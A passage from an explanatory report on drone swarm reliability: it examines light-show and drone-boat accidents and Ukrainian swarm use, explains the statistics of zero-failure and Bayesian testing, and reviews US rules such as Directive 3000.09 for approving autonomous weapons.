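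Once the drones were in the air, the control screen showed the wind speed. Neither pilot knew about this display, because it had arrived with a software update, and it gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. The screen also showed how many drones were out of position: 45 about 15 seconds after the first takeoff, and another 78 over the next 30 seconds. About a quarter of the group was already out of position when the drones started moving toward the show area as programmed. A simple rule, such as holding the show if more than 5% of the drones are out of position, would have stopped them at that point, even if nobody knew about the wind.

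Over the water, the wind reached 18.5 meters per second. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the force on the drones was more than five times what it would have been at the wind speed limit. Drones from the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and collided.

The pilot's first attempt to order the drones to hold position failed because no drones were selected on the screen. Five seconds later the order reached every drone that was still connected, but they couldn't hold position. A quadcopter has to lean into a strong wind to stay in place, and the logs show drones leaning as far as 53 degrees with their motors at full power. At that angle only about 60% of the thrust points upward, so a drone needs about 1.7 times its normal hovering thrust to keep its height. The motors could not supply that, and most of the drones sank slowly into the harbor while still in hold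 mode.

By then the operator had no good alternative. Ordering all the drones home at once would probably have caused more collisions, since they could not avoid each other. Letting them drift would have saved power, but at 18.5 meters per second a drone covers 50 meters in less than three seconds, and the safety zone around the show was only 47 to 54 meters wide. The operator's own table specified about 70 meters for the maximum legal height, assuming wind within the limit. The ATSB calculated that wind at twice the limit would have required more than 100 meters. The safety zone and the drones depended on the same wind limit, so the operator lost both protections when the wind exceeded it.

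The operator now flies a single drone to measure the wind before each show, has fixed points at which the crew must decide whether to continue, and requires two approved pilots. The ATSB also recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alarm. The manufacturer said this was possible and that it was considering it.

### A missing file in Orlando

On December 21, 2024, a drone from a show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The wind was light. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes several mistakes, though its findings may still change.

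About five of the 500 drones would not accept their launch data at first. The crew got all of them onto the network about five minutes before the show and restarted the whole fleet. They removed two drones that still showed faults, and the rest showed green. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, shifted as they moved into their first picture, and collided. The readiness check missed several errors because a green light showed only that a drone was working, not that it had the right flight plan.

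The show was also rotated 7 degrees from its intended position. A rotation of that size moves a point by about 12% of its distance from the center, so a drone 50 meters out would be about 6 meters out of place. Rotating the whole pattern doesn't change the distances between drones, so the error more easily explains why the boundary was too close to the audience than why drones hit each other. However, drones rising from a correctly placed grid into a rotated pattern could cross paths. Someone had also set the electronic fence to 5 meters instead of the company's usual 1 meter, which further reduced the safety area.

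After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show. Pausing the show and recovering the drones would have taken several steps, and the pilot judged that leaving them on their planned paths was safer for the audience. This may well have been right, since the remaining drones landed without further trouble. But it also means that the crew had no stop procedure they trusted more than continuing the show after drones had collided. The company has proposed more time on site, extra training, and a second senior pilot on call to confirm that the crew has completed every step.

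### Groups of three in Ukraine

Most of the many reports of swarms in combat describe something other than a swarm. Veselov (2026), in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms*, calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine and notes that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. In November 2026, LB.ua's Ukrainian article *Від весільного дрона до рою* ("From the wedding drone to the swarm") (2026) still described swarming as the next step for drones.

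The best-documented exception is software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. For *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* in The Wall Street Journal, MacDonald (2025) interviewed a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Analysts told MacDonald that they knew of no earlier routine use of swarm software in combat.

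In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone flies with two drones that carry small bombs. The operator marks an area to search and gives the order to engage when the drones spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone plans a route for the other two, and the drones decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when. If one runs low on battery, the others adjust. Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to fire. That fits the officer's description only if the order to engage counts as the decision, because the software then chooses when to drop the bombs. The article does not cover whether the operator can still cancel the attack after giving the order, which a tester would need to know.

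The groups are small. The officer usually flies three drones and has heard of others flying eight. The company has tested 25 and was preparing a test with more than 100. A hundred missions with three drones are useful evidence about groups of three but much weaker evidence about a group of 25, because three drones form only three pairs and 25 form 300. Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, told MacDonald that the operations fall short of what many would call a full swarm, but even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive.

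Each mission takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of the nine the unit would otherwise need. With three drones, that is still one person per drone, so the saving is smaller than it may sound. It would grow if the same crew could handle eight drones.

The officer also described an early failure in which the drones overloaded their network by exchanging too much information. OFFSET's robots had the same problem when there were more than a few tens of them. Swarmer's groups were probably much smaller, so testers can't assume that a group of eight or ten will avoid this problem.

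Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since announced, in *Multi-drone control* (2026), a different kind of group flight in which operators mark an area on a map and software plans routes to keep a group of cargo drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them and takes manual control of each for the last few minutes. This is closer to a centrally planned fleet than to a swarm, since the announcement does not mention the drones making decisions among themselves.

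The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. It doesn't give the number of deliveries, the size of the groups or the number of drones lost, and the battalion may have changed other things that month, such as how many drones it had. The ministry also calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare because they don't use satellite navigation. But it credits "secure communications" with keeping them on course, and a jammer can attack a radio link too.

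Evidence from other countries is more limited. In 2021, Israeli officials told local media that the army had used a swarm of small drones to find and attack militants in Gaza. MacDonald reports that the army does not appear to have discussed swarming since, which has led some experts to suspect technical problems. The army's silence is weak evidence of such problems, because it might also keep a working weapon secret.

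The Pentagon confirmed that the US has sent BlackSea's drone boats, the type involved in the 2025 accidents, on patrols in the Iran conflict (SOFX, *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms*). Operators can control these boats one at a time or as a swarm (Defense News, 2026). Public reports of the patrols do not show which method the crews used.

In August 2026, Manson described for Bloomberg a demonstration by the drone software company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. Five quadcopters took off together and struck a Cold War British tank with chalk bombs. The operator had picked a separate aiming point on the tank for each drone, and each steered itself over the last 200 meters. A reporter saw the demonstration, so it is better confirmed than most claims about swarms, but the drones had little left to coordinate once they had their aiming points.

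### Causes, and the tests that were missing

Most of these failures had more than one cause. The table separates what started each failure from what made it worse, and lists a fairly cheap check that might have exposed the problem beforehand.

| Failure | What started it | What made it worse | Possible earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle boats, May 2025 | Software | Stopped boats drifted near other vessels | Run the same software setup on a few boats in harbor, then on more |
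| Capsized towboat, June 2025 | Mistaken operator command | An interface that allowed it, and no control from the towboat | Send the wrong command on purpose while the boat is tied up |
| Boat collision, July 2025 | Software | The second boat did not avoid the first | Put a drifting dummy boat in each boat's path |
| Docklands, 2023 | Weather | A wind display that the pilots didn't know about, and an order to hover that the drones couldn't obey | Fly one drone to show height |
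| Orlando, 2024 | A file that the crew did not send | A rotated show, a wrong fence setting and little time | Compare the file and settings on every drone with the plan |
| Swarmer's early network trouble | Radio overload | Not reported | Add drones one at a time and count the messages |

Several of these checks need only one vehicle, and the Orlando check needs no flight. The check for the June accident would also have been quick. A boat with 20 remote commands and five modes, for example, would have 100 combinations, and a crew could try them all at a dock in a day or two. Testers tend to check that the right command works, which would not have revealed that a wrong command could unlock a boat under tow.

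The May failure is harder to judge because Anduril's description of a software fault fits either of two explanations. If every boat had the same wrong setting, testing a single boat at the dock would have revealed it. If the software failed only when many boats joined the network, a test with one boat would have missed the fault, and a test with five might have missed it too.

No team can test for everything that might go wrong, and tests based only on past failures will miss new ones. But the operator in Melbourne had identified a suitable test before its accident. Its wind plan had included the option of sending up a weather drone since June 2023, a month earlier. The ATSB reports in *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone* that the company never added this step to the procedures that crews followed on the day. The pilots did not know about the option, and nobody sent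 up a weather drone.

Interaction among vehicles started only one of the six failures, the overloaded network, although it made the damage worse in the collisions. These cases are too lopsided to show that emergent behavior is a minor risk compared with bad files and wrong buttons, because groups that barely interact will rarely fail through interaction. The light-show drones had no rules for reacting to each other, and the boats were at an early stage. Manson writes that the people behind Replicator, the Pentagon program that was testing the boats in June, were not yet comfortable sending one on a mission that required it to coordinate with other vehicles. As software takes over more of the coordination, failures like those the simulation searches found should become more common, and the ordinary mistakes will continue.

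The accidents also show that a fallback can suit one vehicle but not a group. Idling is reasonable for a malfunctioning boat on an empty sea, but in May the idling boats became a field of obstacles, and in July another boat ran into one that had stalled. Holding position is usually safe for a quadcopter, but in Melbourne it drained the drones' batteries. In Orlando the pilot did not trust the pause procedure enough to use it. Testers usually try a fallback on one aircraft in good conditions. They should also trigger it for the entire group at once, in wind near the limit, with one member stopped in the others' path.

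### What the records leave out

No failure rate can be calculated from these cases, because the necessary totals are missing. Swarmer's user counted more than a hundred uses but did not say how many had worked. Anduril says the reported setbacks are a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. That may be true, and it is a fair objection to judging the company only by its setbacks. But Anduril did not say how many of those tests failed or how many involved groups of vehicles, so buyers can't work out a failure rate from its figure either.

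Secrecy affects which failures become public and how long that takes. The Wall Street Journal revealed the May failure six months later, after seeing the sailors' report. The July collision became known because someone gave Reuters the videos. In its first statement on the June accident, the Navy left open whether a person had made a mistake, and a book published the following year attributed the accident to an operator's error. A failure that hurts nobody, happens far from shore and leaves no video will probably stay unknown. Collisions and capsized boats are therefore overrepresented in public cases compared with quiet failures, such as a group that splits up and leaves half of an area unsearched.

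Secrecy is less of a problem with light show accidents, but investigations of them are slow. The ATSB published its final report two years after the accident. For expendable drones with frequent software updates, a report that late would describe an outdated version of the system, although its findings about procedures and alarms would still apply.

Much of the remaining information comes from people with an interest in the result. Swarmer sells the software it describes and has raised money from American investors. Auterion's chief executive likes to invite visiting investors to drive the target tank. Ukraine's defense ministry wants to expand the system it praises. In Melbourne, the drones' manufacturer analyzed the flight logs and concluded that the wind had exceeded the drones' capability and that the pilot was responsible for checking it. The ATSB compared this analysis with a recording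 of the control screen and footage from six security cameras, and ruled out false navigation signals and a hostile takeover of the drones. No outside body has published a comparable check of the combat reports.

Drones that fail often leave no data. The Melbourne operator could download logs only from drones that had stayed out of the water, at most 73 of the 500. Those drones may have met weaker wind or had stronger motors, so their logs could make the conditions look milder than they were for the rest. The control station's recording filled part of the gap, but only until the station lost contact with nearly 400 drones within 20 seconds. Less was lost in Orlando, where the operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones with their memory cards, police recovered another, and only about five are thought to have sunk in the lake.

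Fewer drones return from combat missions that end badly, so the recovered logs overrepresent successes. Drones could radio back some status data during the flight, such as which neighbors they can hear and which mode they are in. But this would add traffic to a channel that the drones can overload, and the data would stop arriving as soon as a drone lost its link.

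## How many trials would be enough

A test program counts every flight, which accident and combat records do not, but a good swarm may not fail in any of them. A run of successes still puts an upper limit on how often the swarm fails. That limit falls slowly as successful flights are added, so showing that failures are very rare takes thousands of flights.

### What a clean record proves

If a swarm fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A swarm that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row, so ten successes are weak evidence that a swarm's failure rate is below 10%.

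By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With more than a few dozen trials, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it a 95% confidence limit, although it doesn't mean the true failure rate has a 95% chance of being below it. To say that, testers would also have to state how likely they thought each failure rate was before the first flight.

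### 140 trials or six

The collision monitor built by Phillips and colleagues detected all 140 of the collisions the team tried to force. If those were 140 independent trials, the monitor misses fewer than about 2.1% of collisions, at 95% confidence. But the team made only six flights with the full swarm of eight drones. If each swarm flight counts as one trial, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 39%.

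Both cases use the same formula, so the difference comes entirely from what counts as a trial. In each flight, all the drones shared the same wind, software and radio channel, so a badly congested channel could have hidden several collisions at once. Six flights sampled those shared conditions only six times, however many pairs of drones were converging.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give further reasons why software failures come in clusters. A vehicle can enter conditions it handles badly and stay in them for a while, or a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. They define a trial as any set of actions that the assessor chooses to treat as a unit of operation.

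The claim being tested should determine what counts as a trial. A commander estimating how often a swarm flight will end in a collision needs to count swarm flights. An engineer estimating how often the monitor misses an approaching drone can count encounters, but has to adjust for the correlation between encounters in the same flight. If each flight has *m* encounters with a correlation of *r* between them, a standard formula from survey statistics treats *n* encounters as worth roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The table assumes, for illustration, that all 140 attempts took place in the six swarm flights.

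| Correlation within a flight | Equivalent independent trials | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 23% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Even a weak correlation between encounters triples the limit. Testers can't tell from the trials which row is right, because they can't measure how failures cluster until some have occurred.

The team also changed the software between its two rounds of flights. If half of the swarm flights used the final version, that version has had three clean flights, which gives a limit of 63%. The monitor's record is consistent with an excellent monitor but, on the strictest count, doesn't rule out a poor one.

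### The price of one in a thousand

It takes 2,995 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand. The table gives the cost for a swarm of 50 drones, assuming each drone costs $2,000 and can be used only once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials | Drones used | Cost of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 | $2.9 million |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 | $5.9 million |
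| 1% | 299 | 14,950 | $30 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 | $300 million |

The last row would use up about three-quarters as many drones as the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program aims to buy by 2027. Even a swarm with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, would have a 26% chance of failing the test by having at least one failure in 2,995 trials. Allowing one failure would require about 4,740 trials and raise the cost to about $474 million.

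Recovering the drones makes testing much cheaper. If a team loses one drone per trial, 2,995 trials use up about $6 million worth of drones, and most of the cost is in crews, repairs and range time. Time then becomes a tighter limit than money. At two swarm flights a day on 250 days a year, the program would take six years, and two a day is optimistic, since the Naval Postgraduate School set aside nearly four hours to prepare its aircraft for one flight.

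Reusing drones also changes what the trials measure. Flying the same fifty drones 2,995 times tests only one production run, so testers learn little about the next batch. Old drones develop faults that a drone on its first and last flight would never have. A sensible compromise is to recover most of the drones but regularly replace some with new ones from the production line.

### One fault in a hundred drones

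Testing drones one at a time is far cheaper than testing whole swarms, and the results are enough to calculate the swarm's reliability if the drones fail independently. Suppose a mission starts with 100 drones and needs 60 to work, and each works with probability 0.8. On average 80 work, and if failures are independent, fewer than 60 work only about 1.3 times in a million missions.

If there is also a 2% chance that one shared fault, such as a bad software update or a wrong map file, disables every drone, the mission fails about 2% of the time, roughly 15,000 times as often as without that fault. Using 200 drones instead of 100 would leave the failure rate at about 2%, because the fault disables the extra drones too.

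Tests of single drones would barely reveal the shared fault, because it lowers each drone's success rate only from 80% to 78.4%, a difference easily put down to chance. Swarm flights would reveal it clearly, but only if it occurred during one of them. After 35 swarm flights, using 3,500 drones, there is still a 49% chance that nobody has seen it.

A shared problem can do similar damage without disabling every drone. Suppose that on 5% of days, cold or interference lowers each drone's chance of working from 0.8 to 0.6. On those days fewer than 60 drones work about 46% of the time, so the mission fails on about 2.3% of all days. Drones tested one at a time across all days would still work 79% of the time on average.

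### When earlier flights stop counting

The zero-failure limit applies to one version of the software. A team that flies ten missions a week and updates the software every Friday never has more than ten flights with the current version. If only those flights count, its limit never falls below 26%, even after years without a failure. Discarding all the earlier flights after a small change is probably too strict, but keeping them all is risky because Jung and colleagues found that fixes that worked separately could bring old flaws back when combined.

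The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions that testers sampled. Suppose a swarm makes 2,995 flights without a failure in light wind, but 5% of its real missions take place in strong wind. Those flights rule out a failure rate above 0.1% in light wind, but the swarm might still fail every time in strong wind. The limit for all missions together is therefore about 5.1%, and more flights in light wind can't bring it below 5%.

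The US Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems that repeating identical conditions doesn't characterize a system adequately, and it puts the number of possible combinations of conditions in the billions to trillions. Testers don't have to fly them all. If they draw conditions at random, in the proportions expected in use, the limit applies to the average mission. But the sample will miss most rare combinations, and an enemy who discovers one that defeats the swarm can create it repeatedly.

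Doubt about whether trials are independent lowers confidence further, and more flights don't always remove that doubt. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify in a self-driving car's safety monitor after a long run without failures. If the assessor had any doubt that the trials were independent, this confidence rose at first but eventually fell toward zero as the run grew longer, because a very long clean run may be the result of easy conditions. A thousand clean swarm flights in one calm summer should raise the same suspicion.

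### Butler and Finelli's limit

Some reliability claims would take too long to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli made the classic case for this at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, as an airliner's flight controls might require. Such software would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

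They also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

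The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority's answer, so that a wrong answer requires at least two versions to fail together. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 33 million hours. But if two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Drones in a swarm usually run copies of the same program, so there is even less reason to treat their software failures as independent.

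The limit applies only to some claims about a swarm. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate below one in ten million per hour "ultrareliability" and a rate above one in a thousand per hour "low reliability". A swarm that fails one half-hour mission in a thousand has a failure rate of about two in a thousand per hour, which counts as low reliability. Testing for a failure rate that high is expensive but possible.

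If the requirement were less than one serious injury to people on the ground in ten million hours of swarm flight, testers would need about 30 million hours without one. A hundred swarms flying day and night would take 34 years to log that many. No army will run such a test, so the argument for safety has to rest mainly on other measures, such as keeping the swarm away from people.

Other specialists see a similar limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified as relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at a British defense laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

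### Starting with some confidence

The zero-failure limit leaves out anything known about the swarm before its first flight. Bayesian methods start from a stated degree of confidence, based on earlier evidence, and update it after each trial. But the starting assumptions can determine the result, especially when the trials produce no failures.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this danger with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no worse than one in 10,000". The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits the statement. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is below a limit *p* is

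*c*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where *e* is the engineering target and *c* is the starting confidence that the swarm meets it. In the worst case, a good swarm only just meets the target and a bad one is only just over the limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. With a target of one in 10,000 and a limit of one in a thousand, reaching 95% confidence takes this many clean trials:

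| Starting confidence in the target | Clean trials | Cost if all drones are used up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | $83 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | $327 million |
| 10% | 5,710 | $571 million |

The standard method requires 2,995 trials. Strong earlier evidence cuts that number by more than two-thirds, while weak evidence nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting confidence on a simple safety system that engineers can verify thoroughly, and on how often similar systems turned out to be as good as claimed. An on-board collision monitor might eventually qualify as such a system. Nobody has a comparable track record for the group behavior of swarms, and a good score in simulation is a poor substitute because simulators have often ranked designs wrongly.

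Under these methods, a failure during the trials can greatly reduce confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a case where an assessor states so little about their starting beliefs that any failure counts as extremely strong evidence that the software is nearly useless. If the assessor states those beliefs in more detail, confidence can grow again as successes accumulate.

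Poor records can distort the result in the other direction. A safety monitor can err by missing a danger or by intervening without need. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who logs failures without recording which type they were can become far too optimistic, even with a method meant to be conservative. Swarm testers therefore need to log whether a mission failed through a collision, a split in the swarm or needless braking.

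Zhao and colleagues also extend their formula to give an old software version's flights partial credit when the new version is probably no worse. Suppose the old version has made the 830 clean flights above. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, about 240 more clean flights restore 95% confidence. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it takes about 2,200, more than the 830 needed to start again with 90% confidence in the new version itself. A weak belief that an update is harmless therefore helps very little, but regression tests that could raise it from 80% to 99% would save about 2,000 flights.

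*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as winter data increase. The car is also moving to easier conditions, whereas drones usually go from a test range to a battlefield, and few assessors could be 90% confident that the battlefield is no worse.

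### Rare failures, early stops and smaller claims

Rare-event simulation makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then corrects the resulting failure rate. Suppose strong gusts occur on one mission in 1,000 and cause the swarm to fail half the time, so the true failure rate is one in 2,000. Ten thousand ordinary simulation runs would produce about five failures, too few for a good estimate. With importance sampling, testers put strong gusts into half of 1,000 runs and see about 250 failures. Gusts are now 500 times too common, so testers divide the number of failures by 500, which gives 0.5 failures per 1,000 runs, or one in 2,000. This estimate is typically within about 6% of the simulator's true rate, compared with about 45% for the 10,000 ordinary runs.

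Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have tested complete self-driving systems with importance sampling and with the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling in rounds toward the conditions that cause failures. Both methods correct for oversampling those conditions, so they can estimate a failure rate, which a directed search for failures cannot. They require a trustworthy simulator and a known frequency for each condition, and nobody knows how often an enemy will use its next jamming technique.

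Sequential testing saves flights by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose they want to accept a swarm that fails 1% of the time and reject one that fails 10% of the time, with about a 5% risk of error either way. After each flight, they calculate how likely the results so far would be under each failure rate, and they stop when the results are at least 19 times as likely under one rate as under the other. If no flight fails, they accept the swarm after 31 flights. If one fails, they need 57 flights to accept it, and if two of the first 19 fail, they reject it.

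The Department of Defense recommends both sequential testing and Bayesian statistics for autonomous systems. Sequential testing saves flights mostly on bad swarms, which testers can reject early. A good swarm still needs about as many flights as in a fixed test, which takes 29 to rule out a 10% failure rate. Testers also have to set the stopping rule in advance, because a team that stops whenever its record looks good will accept too many bad swarms.

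The cheapest remedy is to make a narrower claim about what the swarm can do. The department's guidebook describes task-based certification, in which a system is approved for one task at a time, much as a trainee is. For example, the claim might be that 20 drones running a particular software version can search open ground in light wind while losing contact with each other on fewer than 10% of flights. With the same $2,000 drones, the 29 flights without lost contact needed to support that claim would cost about $1.2 million, even if no drones came back.

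Running more tests gives an unreliable swarm more chances to pass one by luck. A swarm that fails 10% of the time at each of ten tasks has about a 5% chance of passing any given test, but about a 38% chance of passing at least one. If the program reports only the tasks that the swarm passed, a buyer can't tell whether the swarm is good at them or was lucky.

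## Official rules and the written case for release

After testing, someone has to decide whether a swarm is ready for ordinary units. American rules require testers of autonomous weapons to look for emergent behavior but set no pass mark, and the main directive does not cover swarms of unarmed scouts. The most detailed testing advice is optional. The decision therefore depends heavily on how well the people who want to release a swarm can support a specific claim with their evidence.

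### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets conditions for design and testing, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons. It doesn't ban any weapons, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that it does.

Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and that it stays within the area and timeframe its commander intended. Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". These requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including fast-track purchases of cheap armed drones.

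The directive gives no number for "sufficient confidence" and doesn't define emergent behavior. One program could fly 29 swarm missions without a failure, which rules out a failure rate above 10% at 95% confidence. Another could fly 299 and rule out a rate above 1%, and both could say they had complied. The directive makes the Pentagon's research office responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. It also ties the standard of testing to the harm an unintended attack could do, which is a good reason not to have one number for every weapon.

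The rules on software updates fit single drones better than swarms. After the first operational test, testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and identify any new "operating states". A drone's states might be searching, attacking and returning, but a swarm can start behaving differently without any drone gaining a new state. In the Bordeaux flights by Verdoucq and colleagues, a higher alignment weight turned a loose cloud into a school, while each drone ran the same program in the same mode. Testers would need to define states for the group as well, such as "cloud", "school" and "split", which the directive's wording allows but doesn't require.

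### Which swarms need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before units receive them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and needs no senior approval.

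Whether a swarm counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the targets, regardless of how much the drones decide among themselves. Suppose an operator selects a particular formation of ten tanks, and fifty drones divide up the tanks, plan their routes and time their attacks. The swarm is probably semi-autonomous, because the definition lets such a weapon rank selected targets and choose when to fire. If the operator instead tells the same drones to attack any tank they find in a valley, they become an autonomous weapon. The coordination software could be identical in both cases, with the same risk that the swarm splits or converges on one point.

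Other exemptions could cover swarms. Interceptor drones that defend a base against a mass attack may need no senior approval if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the review. That could mean no program met the conditions or some received waivers. The statement also predates the current text.

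Unarmed platforms fall outside the directive, even if they find targets for artillery. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a broader definition of an autonomous weapon that would include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This would bring more swarms under the directive, although coverage would still depend on whether a system selects targets, not on whether its drones coordinate.

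The directive exempts early research only from senior review, a narrower exemption than some accounts suggest. Its general rules still cover design and testing. Senior review starts at formal development, which for smaller programs begins after the preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A team could therefore fly an experimental armed swarm on a range for years without senior approval. This is reasonable because reviewers need evidence from early flights, but an experiment could gradually turn into a deployment. On paper the directive prevents this, because putting even a prototype into operational use counts as fielding.

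### The manual for operational tests

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), is also binding. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems in general, so it can apply to unarmed scout drones.

It defines emergent behavior as unexpected patterns that arise from interactions between simple components. This is narrower than the usual meaning in swarm research, where a flock that forms as its designers intended is also emergent. Test teams must document any emergent behavior they see and characterize it "as the AI-enabled or autonomous DoD system learns and changes its behavior". That wording doesn't fit a swarm with fixed, hand-written rules well, because such a swarm can get stuck or split without learning anything.

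The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI because the test procedures for them weren't mature enough when the department wrote it. It therefore doesn't cover drones that learned to coordinate by trial and error in simulation, or drones that take orders from a language model. Both are harder to test than drones that follow hand-written rules. Leaving them out may be more honest than inventing a procedure, but it gives a program manager with a learned swarm less binding guidance than one with a simple swarm.

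The requirement that testers keep an independent set of test data that developers never see would transfer well to swarms. The set could be photographs for software that recognizes vehicles, or fifty combinations of wind, lost links, failed drones and starting positions for a swarm. Developers could not tune the swarm to these scenarios, as they can to the ones in a simulator they use every day. Once developers have seen a scenario that made the swarm fail and fixed the fault, that scenario is no longer independent, and testers need a new one.

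The manual also calls for monitoring after release and for ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. A buyer of one-way drones would have to decide in advance what each drone should transmit before it is lost.

### Advice on coverage and groups

The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is the most useful of the three documents for planning a test, but nobody has to follow it. The US Department of Defense states that the guidebook "is not a directive" and doesn't claim that the methods in it guarantee success.

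The department accepts that no team can test every way an autonomous system might interact with the world. It advises testers to start with many cheap simulations of individual components, then drop the conditions in which the system obviously fails or easily succeeds, so they can use expensive tests for the conditions in between. If a realistic test contradicts the simulations, they should fix the model and run the simulations again.

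For a swarm, this method can discard the wrong conditions. A tester who relied on the simulations by Verdoucq's team might have dropped an alignment weight that looked like an easy pass but left the swarm unsettled outdoors. Testers can guard against this by flying a random sample of the conditions that the simulator rates as safe. If 10% of those conditions are unsafe, a sample of 22 has about a 90% chance of including at least one, though the problem may take several flights to show.

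The guidebook also suggests that fast simulation can examine trillions of scenarios. If a computer runs a ten-minute mission a thousand times faster than real time, each run takes 0.6 seconds. A trillion runs would then take about 19,000 years on one processor, or nearly two years on 10,000. That might be worthwhile for a component that stays the same for a decade, but it isn't feasible for swarm software that changes every week.

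The department warns that integration testing is necessary for groups of autonomous systems but can't be relied on to detect all emergent behavior. It advises testing at several levels, from single components up to teams of systems. In its lists of methods for each type of problem, runtime assurance, the on-board monitoring that can block an unsafe action, appears under both test coverage and integration. Adversarial testing appears under neither, although the department recommends it for finding vulnerabilities that an enemy could exploit. This separation is artificial for swarms because an attack on the drones' radios also attacks their ability to coordinate. A program that gave these topics to separate test teams could easily miss that effect.

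| Document | Status | What it asks for on emergent behavior | Main gap for swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Analysis of unanticipated behavior | No pass mark, and unarmed swarms are outside it |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Characterize and document it | Leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI |
| 2025 guidebook | Advice | Test interactions at several levels | A program can ignore it |

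### Faster purchases and fewer testers

Since mid-2025, the Pentagon has made cheap drones much easier to buy. In July of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. He also let colonels and Navy captains buy and test them on their own authority. A year later, he created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

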